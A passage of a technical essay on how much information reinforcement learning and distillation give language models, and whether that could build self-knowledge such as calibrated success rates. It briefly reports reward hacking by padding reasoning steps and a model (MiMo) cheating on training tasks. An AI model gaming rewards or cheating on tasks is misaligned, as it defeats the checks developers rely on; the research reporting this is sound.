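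Part of the problem is how training combines the step scores. If it adds them up, ten steps worth 0.9 each get twice the reward of five, so a model can raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites work that identifies this summing as a main cause of reward hacking. That work greatly reduces hacking by using the lowest future score instead, which extra steps can't raise.

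Summing step scores failed badly in a 2026 student project for a Stanford course. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics using summed scores from a Math-Shepherd model. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to a peak of about 48%, then fell to zero within 80 training steps. The model had learned to write more and more reasoning steps until it hit the length limit without giving an answer. The project counted every new line as a step, which probably made the problem worse.

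Theory partly answers how much step scores could help under better conditions. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards, as long as the data cover the steps that other policies would take. A polynomial factor can still be large in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that training a verifier on chains of n steps takes about n / ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, because outcome labels don't identify which step went wrong. That ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

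### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation avoids having to define a step by scoring every token. The student, the model in training, writes a response to a prompt. The software then runs a stronger model, the teacher, over the student's text and records the probability that the teacher would have given each token. Each token's score is

log π_T(token) − log π(token)

where π_T is the teacher's probability and π the student's, both given the text so far. The update uses this score as the token's advantage. In the version that Thinking Machines tested, each token gets credit only for its own score, with nothing added for what happens later.

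Averaged over the tokens that the student might write next, the score is minus the reverse KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_T) = Σ π(v) × log(π(v) / π_T(v))

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary. A KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero only if they are identical. This one is "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's.

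Suppose the student starts its solution to 5 + 2 × 3 with "5" 60% of the time, to add first, and with "2" 40% of the time, to multiply first. The teacher's probabilities are 6% and 94%. In natural logarithms, "5" scores −2.3 and "2" scores +0.85. The average score is −1.04, so the reverse KL divergence is 1.04 nats, or 1.5 bits. If the student then writes "5 + 2 is 7, and 7 × 3 is", the teacher, like the student, gives "21" a high probability, so that token scores close to zero. The update corrects the order of operations and leaves the multiplication alone, whereas an outcome reward would penalise both.

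In reported results, distillation used much less computation than fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 60% on AIME after supervised fine-tuning, and raised its score to 70% with about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. They extrapolated the earlier gains from fine-tuning to estimate that further fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions would have taken 9 times as much computation if those solutions already existed, and 30 times as much otherwise. The Qwen team had previously reached 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning.

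In a more direct comparison, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning and then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer steps and with 50 to 100 times less computation. But reinforcement learning first had to find the strategy that the copy learned. Part of the saving also came from shorter responses, so it doesn't measure the value of the extra bits alone.

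### Most of the scores are redundant

*SRPO* (2026) attributes the efficiency of distillation to the number of bits it supplies. On this account, T scored tokens supply on the order of T bits, and this T-fold increase directly speeds up learning. If that were right, scoring a tenth of the tokens should be far less effective than scoring them all.

But several experiments found that a teacher's token-level scores overlap heavily. Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, collected a student's attempts at one mathematics problem and divided the first 4,096 tokens of each into four equal blocks. Training on a single block closed about 92% of the gap between the student's and the teacher's token probabilities in that block. It also closed 46.5% to 70.4% of the gap in the other blocks, because the same correction applies in many places.

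Scoring every token mainly ensures that the few important ones get scored. In *DIAL-OPD* (2026), a small student reached 38.4% accuracy when training used a random 80% of its tokens and 30.2% when it used all of them. Training can use even fewer tokens if they are chosen more carefully. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) kept the 10% of tokens where the teacher's own training had changed its predictions most, and did better than using every token in seven of eight settings. *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) matched or beat using every token in some settings with only 0.1% to 1% of them. In *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, Ko, Abdali and colleagues (2026) found that most scores are close to zero and estimated that the most negative 1% account for over 95% of the strength of early updates.

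Gernitis's student project tested whether denser rewards need a larger adapter, as they eventually should if they put more information into the weights. Gernitis compared outcome, step and token scores across five adapter sizes and full training, with three runs of each. A rank-1 adapter did about as well as full training every time. Gernitis concludes that this falsifies the bit-counting argument, but that is too strong, because the runs were probably too short to fill even the smallest adapter. Each run had only 1,600 episodes of at most 1,536 tokens, or under 2.5 million tokens in total. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about a million parameters, which can hold some 2 million bits by the usual estimate, so nearly every token would have had to supply a full bit to fill it. With 100 test problems, the project also couldn't detect differences of a few points. Still, the densest signal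 produced the smallest gain, with accuracy reaching about 43% with the teacher's scores and 52% with outcome rewards.

Token scores also become less useful in long responses. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, had a teacher take over partly written student solutions. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. When they allowed responses of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens during training, the student's alignment with the teacher eventually collapsed. The instability started at the end of the responses and spread towards the beginning. A teacher's token scores may therefore be least reliable in long agent episodes, where outcome rewards are sparsest.

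### A teacher that has seen the answer

Self-distillation removes the need for a stronger model because the same network serves as both student and teacher, with the solution added to the teacher's prompt. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) matched GRPO this way in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* with 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens, partly because they capped each response at 1,024 tokens instead of 16,384.

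This is an extreme case of correlated scores. An observer who knows the network's weights and the student's text needs only the solution to compute every token score, so all the scores together can't supply more bits than the solution contains. If the teacher is given only the final answer to 5 + 2 × 3, and the observer considers sixteen answers equally likely, a thousand token scores supply at most 4 bits in total. A worked solution contains more information, but it also makes the teacher's scores less useful to a student that hasn't seen it.

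*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models that reason at length before answering. Self-distillation with full solutions lowered each model's average score across three mathematics competitions. The largest fall was from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%. Scores fell mainly when the models had room for long reasoning, with limits of 32,000 tokens or more. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the models did as well as before training or better.

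The loss appears to come from putting the solution in the teacher's prompt. The model that lost 17% improved to 39.2% when it learned from a larger teacher without the solution, but fell to 35.0% when that larger teacher could see it. In one response that reached the right answer, the teacher with the solution gave the word "but" a score of −12.7 at a point where the student was reconsidering. Kaur and colleagues suggest a plausible but unestablished explanation, which is that a teacher given the answer rarely needs to reconsider, so its scores discourage reconsidering in a student that does need to.

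In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" in a model's reasoning. On problems that were difficult for it, the model used 182.5 of these words per response without help and 8.8 with the full solution in its prompt. Fine-tuning the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution in the prompt cut its AIME score from 54.8% to 20.2%, while fine-tuning on 800 correct responses written without help cut it only to 51.0%. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar drop, from 80.0% to 43.3%, after training a larger model on its own reasoning with expressions of doubt suppressed.

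Noticing its own mistakes helps a model in long episodes, but an informed teacher can train it to stop doing so. For self-knowledge, this is worse than a signal with too few bits.

### What the extra bits describe

The objection's first premise, that an episode supplies at most one bit, does not hold for dense scoring. Whether dense scoring also helps a model learn about itself depends on what the scores describe, and they usually describe something other than the model.

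A step checker assesses the task. The step 7 × 3 = 21 is correct whoever wrote it, so a mark on it gives no information about the model that wrote it. Completion-based scores are an exception if the student is also the completer, because c_t is then the student's own chance of success from that point. But training uses this number to make good steps more likely, not to teach the model to state it. Developers can also use a different model as the completer. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, so a reward can work well even when it measures a different model's chance of success.

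A teacher's token scores reflect how the teacher reasons. Li and colleagues showed this by distilling into a model that reinforcement learning had improved. When they used its earlier, weaker version as the teacher, the model lost all of those gains. When they used a larger teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, the student's performance fell to about the same level. In both cases, the student moved towards the teacher's way of reasoning even though this made it perform worse.

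The scores show where the student and the teacher differ, and many of those differences are the student's mistakes. An observer could use them to describe the student's weaknesses in detail. But the update only works to remove each difference. As with outcome rewards, changing a habit doesn't teach the student that it had the habit.

Copying a teacher can even give the student false beliefs about itself. If a teacher gets 95% of long multiplications right and says so, a student that gets 25% right will learn to claim 95%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a student may not inherit its teacher's calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, and that a weaker student may be too optimistic in situations that only the teacher can handle. Training on the student's own text might reduce this problem, but the survey found no study that had tested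 this.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, measured the effect in self-distillation, where the teacher is justifiably confident because it can see the solution. Stated confidence rose in all eight combinations of model, task and method. In the paper's own figures, accuracy rose more, so the gap between the two narrowed every time, although the paper describes the result as worsening overconfidence. The clearer damage was to the model's ability to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. On a tool-use task, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model originally gave a correct answer strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in 40% of comparisons. After one form of self-distillation, this fell to 8.5% because the model stated near-certainty for almost every answer.

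The same paper shows that dense training can teach a model about itself if developers supply the information. Zhang, Peng and colleagues had the student attempt each problem several times, calculated its pass rate and wrote that number into the training text in place of the stated confidence. On the tool-use task, average confidence fell from 99.6% to 69.9%, within a point of the model's accuracy, and the share of correctly ordered comparisons rose to 55.5%. Eight attempts per problem were enough. The resulting pass rate can take only nine values, so it carries at most 3.2 bits, all from ordinary pass-or-fail verdicts.

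## Does the scale of training make up for the few bits?

Even one bit per episode adds up over millions of episodes. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps by reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million episodes. At one bit per episode, the figure Thinking Machines used, the whole run gives 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

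The true figure is much lower if most questions had a single right answer. The run went through its question set 1.6 times, so there were about 208,000 different questions, some with 16 attempts and the others with 32. A question with a single right answer can provide at most about 4.1 bits over 16 attempts and 5.0 bits over 32, so the limit for the whole run is about 1 million bits. This lower limit doesn't apply to programming tasks.

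### Episode budgets since R1-Zero

Developers now spend far more on each episode, but they don't always run more episodes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the electronics company Xiaomi, describes training a trillion-parameter model. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 episodes of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million. The report's timeline covers 30 steps. If that was the whole run, it had about 750,000 episodes, a seventh of R1-Zero's total.

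Some runs on small models have similar budgets. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 1,000 steps of 4,096 episodes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 460 steps of 1,024 episodes. *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 251,906 episodes in 40 steps.

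*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) doesn't give an episode count, but it reports that post-training used more than 10% as much computation as pretraining and included thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates each token as well as training on it, and generating takes about a third as much arithmetic as training. If pretraining used 15 trillion tokens, a tenth of its computation would be enough for about 1.1 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, which is 110 million episodes of 10,000 tokens or 11 million of 100,000. This range is probably too high, because post-training also includes supervised stages and hardware generates text less efficiently than it trains on it.

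| Training run | Episodes per step × steps | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 512 × 10,400 | 5.3 million |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Sheng and colleagues) | 4,096 × 1,000 | 4.1 million |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 25,088 × 30 | 0.75 million |
| Qwen3-4B (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*) | 1,024 × 460 | 0.47 million |
| *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* | about 6,300 × 40 | 0.25 million |
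| DeepSeek-V3.2 | unknown × thousands | 11 to 110 million (rough estimate) |

### How many episodes would a table of success rates take?

Suppose again that a detailed self-model is a table of success rates on 10,000 kinds of task. For a rate near 50%, an estimate from n independent attempts has a standard error of √(0.25 / n). Reducing that error to 0.1 takes 25 attempts per kind of task, so the whole table takes 250,000. R1-Zero's run had 21 times that many episodes, MiMo's had three times that many, and even the 40-step run had just enough.

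By this count, the objection fails. But the count includes every episode as if it were an independent test, and repeated attempts at one problem reveal little about other problems of the same kind. R1-Zero's 208,000 questions come to about 21 per kind. In the worst case, the model always solves some of them and never solves the rest, so attempts after the first add no information. The standard error is then about 0.11, slightly above the target. MiMo's 30 steps used at most 47,040 prompts, or fewer than five per kind, which makes the worst-case error about 0.23. Real tasks also don't divide evenly into 10,000 kinds. For example, 68% of MiMo's were coding tasks.

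The table would also need recent results, because R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The last tenth of the run had about 530,000 episodes but only about 33,000 questions, or three of each kind.

The same rewards also have to teach the model the tasks. In principle, one verdict could serve both purposes, since learning to solve a problem doesn't use up the information about how often the model solves it. But a policy gradient uses the verdict only to make a particular response more or less likely.

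A bigger problem is that no part of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, requires such a table. The training software even calculates something close to it. GRPO gets its baseline by averaging the 16 verdicts on each question, which estimates the model's pass rate with a standard error of at most 0.125. R1-Zero's run produced 332,800 of these averages, which the software used to calculate the advantages but never included in the text that the model trained on. Developers could add them to that text with almost no extra computation, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues did in their confidence experiment. The number of verdicts is therefore less of a limit than how training uses them.

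### Why more computation buys fewer bits than expected

Dwarkesh Patel writes the information gained per unit of computation as a product:

bits / FLOP = samples / FLOP × bits / sample

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a sample here is one episode. Both factors can fall as training continues.

Longer episodes reduce the first factor. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the model's training accuracy rose from 7% to about 50%, while its median response grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens. The most information an average verdict could carry, by the entropy formula, rose from 0.37 bits to 1 bit. But the median response was 7.5 times as long, so the limit per token fell by nearly two-thirds. If responses keep lengthening in proportion to the number of episodes, total computation grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times as much computation allows only ten times as many episodes.

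Model size has a similar effect. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that a larger model uses more computation per token, so it gets fewer rollouts or updates from the same budget. Xiaomi trained a smaller MiMo model with the same batch size for $0.9 million, about a third of what the large one cost.

Pass rates near 0 or 1 reduce the second factor. A model with a 1% pass rate fails all 16 attempts at a problem 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from such a group under GRPO. Average accuracy doesn't show how many problems have these extreme pass rates. A training accuracy of 50% could mean that the model has an even chance on every problem, or that it always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, in which case the verdicts supply no information. In the run above, accuracy levelled off after about 150 steps, and the remaining 310 steps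 used more than 300,000 episodes for little gain.

Repeating problems also reduces the number of bits a run can supply. In Sheng and colleagues' run, the model made 4.1 million attempts at about 53,000 mathematics problems, or about 77 per problem. Each problem has one right answer, so 77 attempts at it supply at most log₂ 78 ≈ 6.3 bits. This limits the whole run to about 330,000 bits, or 0.08 bits per episode.

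These effects may help to explain why reinforcement learning scales poorly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more computation at inference takes about 10,000 times more computation in training. A shortage of bits could produce this pattern only if the number of bits per token fell as training grew, as it does when episodes lengthen. A constant shortage would multiply the computation needed for every level of performance by the same factor. Even so, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share of computation for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget, because further pretraining brings diminishing returns.

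### What curricula and variety restore

The simplest remedy for uninformative verdicts is to discard them. Xiaomi drops every group in which all attempts pass or all fail, and generates more until the batch is full. This raises the number of bits per retained episode but wastes the computation used on discarded ones. At a 1% pass rate, filling a batch requires generating nearly seven groups for each one kept. A curriculum, which gives the model problems suited to its current ability, avoids most of this waste. If it holds back a problem until the model's pass rate on it reaches 20%, about 97% of groups contain both passes and failures.

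Filtering removes the clearest evidence of what the model can't do at all and what it never gets wrong, and it distorts the success rates in between. For a problem with a 1% pass rate, the filter keeps a group only if at least one attempt succeeds, so the average success rate in the retained groups is about 6.7%. A model that somehow learned its success rates from these episodes would greatly overestimate its ability on hard problems.

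More detailed grading can raise the limit above one bit per episode. For many of MiMo's coding tasks, a second model compares the attempts that passed the tests and shifts credit towards the better ones. If 8 of 16 attempts pass, a strict ranking of those 8 could add up to log₂(8!) ≈ 15 bits, raising the group's limit from 16 bits to about 31. The extra bits are about code quality, so they help with self-knowledge only where writing good code depends on self-knowledge.

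New problems avoid the waste of repeated attempts, and variety can also help a model on tasks it hasn't trained on. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 20,000 problems of one type with 20,000 spread over four types of coding exercise. The varied set led to better results on mathematics, which neither set included. Xiaomi varied the harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its context. The average pass rate on three harnesses that the model hadn't trained with rose from about 50% to 66%.

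More varied training environments should make some self-knowledge more useful. A model that always works with the same tools can learn fixed habits that suit its weaknesses, but across thousands of environments it may do better with a general ability to notice when it is likely to fail. That is a reason to expect training to favor such an ability, but these experiments measured only task performance.

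### One megabyte against ten gigabytes

Another way to compare the stages of training is to estimate the smallest file that could hold what each one added. By one informal estimate, DeepSeek-V3, the pretrained model behind R1-Zero, would not compress much below 10 gigabytes, while about 1 megabyte of transcripts could hold what R1-Zero's reinforcement learning added, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on those transcripts would presumably produce something close to R1-Zero.

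One megabyte is 8 million bits, close to the 5.3 million from counting episodes, but the agreement is partly coincidence. Transcripts contain wording and layout that the rewards didn't determine, and 5.3 million is too high because questions were repeated. Other work suggests that a much smaller file might be enough. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes a method that trains a large teacher by reinforcement learning, then distils it into an update that compresses to a few kilobytes, or tens of thousands of bits. It hasn't been shown that an update of this size could reproduce all of R1-Zero's abilities.

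R1-Zero's reinforcement learning probably used well under a tenth of the computation of V3's pretraining. Its responses had a limit of 32,768 tokens, which DeepSeek doubled after step 8,200. Even if every response had reached the limit, the run would have had about 210 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion in pretraining. The informal estimate would make reinforcement learning 10,000 times less efficient, but only if the two stages also used about the same amount of computation. Correcting for the difference would bring the gap below 1,000.

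The main counterargument is that bits are a poor measure of capability. R1-Zero's rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than 0.01% of 10 gigabytes, yet the model's accuracy on AIME rose fivefold. If rewards supplied only a millionth of the information in OpenAI's o3, o3 still improved on GPT-4o by far more than that share would suggest.

A model can improve without new rewards. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, combined the weight changes from two saved versions of a model from the same training run. The combined model scored 54.2% on AIME, compared with 50.8% for the best of 19 saved versions. With 30 problems and four attempts at each, the difference is only four correct answers, but the combined model also beat both source versions on eight other mathematics benchmarks.

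The counterargument shows that a few bits can change a model a lot, but it doesn't show that the changes include a detailed self-model. A few bits could affect self-knowledge as much as they affected mathematics only if pretraining had already supplied most of that knowledge and the rewards depended on it.

### Rollouts as training text for later models

Developers normally generate new rollouts after each update instead of reusing old ones. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is because the policy keeps changing. But old rollouts can still train another model, or the same model from an earlier starting point. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how DeepSeek generated candidate responses with a checkpoint from partway through R1's training, kept the best and mixed them with other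 data to make about 800,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. For V3.2, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained the final model on their outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialists in a similar way but combining them through on-policy distillation.

Sheng and colleagues tested how much of a training run can be reproduced from its saved rollouts. When they repeated the original policy-gradient updates on those rollouts, accuracy fell almost to zero within 100 steps. Once the model being trained differs slightly from the one that wrote the rollouts, GRPO-style baselines can push the two further apart. Supervised fine-tuning, with one update on each saved batch in the original order, closely reproduced the whole learning curve, even though it used no rewards and treated right and wrong answers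 alike.

Repeated training on only the last batch of rollouts, 0.1% of the total, brought the original model to within one percentage point of the final model on three sets of benchmarks. On a set of logic puzzles, the gap fell from 71.9 points to 0.9. A smaller model from another family needed the last 50 batches to get that close. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding better behaviour, and that copying that behaviour afterwards takes comparatively little.

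This gives the informal megabyte estimate some support. If the 4,096 responses in the last batch averaged 1,000 tokens, they would fill about 16 megabytes as plain text and considerably less after compression. But the model was several hundred times smaller than R1-Zero and learned a narrower range of tasks.

Reusing rollouts as training data turns one verdict per episode into thousands of tokens to predict, but by the data-processing inequality those tokens can't contain more information about the checker than the original rewards supplied. Reuse does let information from separate runs accumulate. Sheng and colleagues trained one model on the rollouts of a mathematics specialist and a puzzle specialist, and it came close to both in their own areas. Over several generations of models, the episodes behind a model's training data could far outnumber those in any single run.

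The gain is smaller for self-knowledge. Training a model on fresh samples of its own unlabelled text gives an expected update of zero, because the model already assigns that text the right probabilities. A later model trained on an earlier model's rollouts learns to copy its behaviour, including its mistakes, but not to describe that behaviour. It can also pick up outdated habits. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the batches in reverse order, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 57% to 70%, then fell back to 57% as the model reached the earliest text.

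Rollouts become much more informative about a model when someone adds a description of what went wrong. In early experiments, Xiaomi found that MiMo tended to cheat on its tasks. For mid-training, Xiaomi turned these cases into examples in which the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, rewrites the step and continues with the task as specified. A reward of 0 would only have discouraged the cheating, whereas each token of this text gives the model information about what it tends to do wrong. Xiaomi reports that the examples improved the model's alignment, but doesn't report whether the model could then predict when it would cheat.

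## How much self-knowledge is there before reinforcement learning begins?

Long rollouts, token-level scores and larger runs all increase the number of bits training supplies. The remaining reply is that a few bits may be enough, because pretraining has already built most of what a self-model needs. Training would then only have to select an existing read-out rather than store a table of success rates. The strength of this reply depends on how many fewer bits it takes to elicit self-knowledge than to teach it, and on how much self-knowledge pretrained models have.

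### Measuring elicitation in bits

In January 2026, Donoway and colleagues proposed a measure called excess description length (EDL). Suppose Alice has a set of training questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Both start with the same model. Alice sends Bob each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an answer with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Both then train their copies on that answer before Alice sends the next one. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice.

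Some of the bits that Alice sent improved the model. The rest are what such answers would have cost even with the finished model, and EDL subtracts them:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the number of bits the model needs to encode answer yᵢ to question xᵢ before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the average number of bits the finished model needs to encode the answer to a new question. If the answers are random, EDL is about zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions.

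One of the paper's toy models is the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to get every coupon at least once. This problem fits the earlier table of 10,000 pass rates, each in one of eight bands. Suppose developers train a model on questions about its own pass rates, choosing a kind of problem at random each time, and the model memorises each entry after one example. An entry takes 3 bits to encode when it first appears and none after that. Covering all 10,000 kinds takes about 98,000 examples on average, by which point the EDL is 30,000 bits. EDL per example rises from 0.14 bits after 1,000 examples to about 0.9 after 18,000, then falls as most questions become repeats.

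Now suppose the model can already work out its pass rates, but is equally likely to take the question as being about itself or about a typical student. The first example on which the two answers differ takes 1 bit to encode and shows the model which answer to give. The total EDL is 1 bit, and EDL per example only falls from then on. Donoway and colleagues use the shape of this curve to distinguish elicitation, where EDL per example falls from the start, from teaching, where it can rise first.

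*Bits That Count*, a 2026 ICML paper, applies EDL to real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large share of a model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a model was first taught a skill such as multiplication. This turned a later task from teaching into elicitation and cut the information required by a factor of 10 to 100, which is good evidence that the difference is caused by prior knowledge rather than by some tasks being easier than others.

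*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Morris and colleagues used GRPO to train updates of only 13 numbers, which suggests that reinforcement learning can work with similarly small changes.

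These results make the reply plausible, but they don't establish it for self-knowledge. They come from ordinary tasks such as arithmetic, and EDL so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. Because a reward can reinforce only what the model already produces, eliciting an ability through rewards may take far more episodes than its EDL suggests.

### Knowing what it knows

The oldest evidence of latent self-knowledge comes from testing whether models can predict if their answers are right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied models of up to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of which had only been pretrained. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the larger models gave their answers closely matched how often those answers were right. The researchers then had the models answer open questions, showed them their own answers and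 asked whether each was true. With worked examples in the prompt, the models' probabilities were well calibrated on this task too.

Judging an answer doesn't necessarily require self-knowledge. The models could have assessed someone else's answer in the same way, and the set-up didn't identify which text was their own. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the chance that they would answer it correctly. Estimates from models trained only on trivia still helped separate the arithmetic, coding and story-completion problems that a model could solve from those it couldn't, but the probabilities themselves were often wrong on these new tasks.

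This suggests that pretraining supplies a sense of relative difficulty that carries over between tasks, while further training has to set the overall level for each kind of task. Choosing that level from eight bands would take only 3 bits per kind of task. However, the sense of difficulty may not be specific to the model, because many questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that models were only slightly better at predicting their own knowledge than another model's.

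Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why pretraining should produce self-knowledge. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. When base models (pretrained only) answered directly, this confidence closely matched their accuracy, even for models with under a billion parameters.

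Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering the probability of its favourite answers would reduce the pretraining loss, so training should make that correction if it is easy to learn. To apply it, the network must identify which questions it is 70% confident on before it writes the first word. A well-calibrated model should therefore contain an estimate of which answers it might give and how likely it is to give each one. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small adapters to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question. Models that learned this easily also tended to be well calibrated.

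This is the best evidence for the reply, because the information is about one particular model's success and no text had to describe that model. A calibrated model doesn't have to learn the map from ten confidence levels to pass rates, estimated earlier at about 30 bits, because its confidence already equals its average accuracy. It only has to learn to state that confidence in words. However, calibration only holds on average, so it doesn't reveal which of the questions the model answers with 70% confidence it will get wrong.

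Later training can damage this knowledge. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and found that the base version and the one with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained on preferences with DPO. Models with full post-training were often overconfident. The damage may be easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that adjusting only the temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens all the probabilities, made models trained on human feedback fairly well calibrated on several tests.

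Base models were underconfident when they reasoned before answering school mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues expected reasoning to cause trouble because a model often can't tell what it will conclude until it has worked through the problem. The self-knowledge that pretraining supplies most reliably is therefore least dependable on long reasoning problems, which are a major use of outcome rewards.

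### Predicting its own answers

In the 2024 experiments by Binder and colleagues, models were poor at predicting their own responses before they trained on the task. Llama 3.1 70B was right 26.4% of the time, compared with 48.5% afterwards. Before that training, no model did much better than always guessing the most common answer, so any self-knowledge they had didn't help them much when they were asked.

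The strongest sign that the knowledge was already there is that the trained models could predict more about their behaviour than the training examples contained. Each example gave only the model's most likely response, without its probability or the alternatives. Yet the trained models' predictions also reflected the probabilities of their second and third most likely responses, information that must have come from the network itself. In one test, the average deviation between predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on the model's own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's.

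Binder and colleagues used 30,000 examples, which seems like a lot for elicitation, but fewer might have been enough. EDL could measure how much of the information in those examples the models absorbed.

### Describing behaviour that nobody described

In 2025, Betley and colleagues tested whether models could describe habits they had just acquired. Bozoukov and colleagues report that Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without any description of it, and that the models could then state what they had learned to do. One set of examples contained risky choices between gambles, and another contained insecure code. In a third, the model played a game in which it had to get its partner to say a secret word without saying the word itself.

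In November 2025, Bozoukov and colleagues asked how small an update could produce this effect. They trained a rank-1 adapter on one matrix in a single layer and compared it with rank-32 adapters throughout the network. They then tried to replace the small adapter with a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's activations. They derived one such vector by comparing activations with and without the adapter over the last 20 tokens of a prompt and taking the main direction of the difference. They trained another directly on the example responses.

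The test questions were short and direct, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" For the word game, some questions asked the model to pick its target from a list or give a dictionary definition of it. The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

| Trained behaviour | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | Rank-32 adapters, all layers | Steering vector from the adapter | Steering vector trained directly |
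|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky gambles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 82% | 76% | 87% |
| Word game, target "ring" | 66% | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Word game, target "spring" | 56% | 68% | 53% | 61% |

The smallest update did about as well as the largest on gambles and code, but somewhat worse on the game, which involves more complicated behaviour. A single vector reproduced most of the adapter's effect in every case. This fits the earlier explanation that a single shift towards risk changes both choices and self-descriptions, which would happen only if previous training had already connected the two.

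This shows that a self-description can require very little capacity, but not that an outcome reward would produce one, because all the training was supervised and every token of the examples contributed to the update. The models were also instruction-tuned, that is, already trained to follow instructions and answer as an assistant, so it is impossible to say how much of the connection came from pretraining.

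Reinforcement learning might still get the same result in the gambling case. A model that sometimes picks the risky option would earn rewards for it, and if training found a similar vector, the model's self-description should change too. Reinforcement learning would be much less likely to work for a behaviour the model almost never produces, such as aiming for one particular secret word. GRPO similarly failed to teach the planted codes in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

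### One adapter for many models

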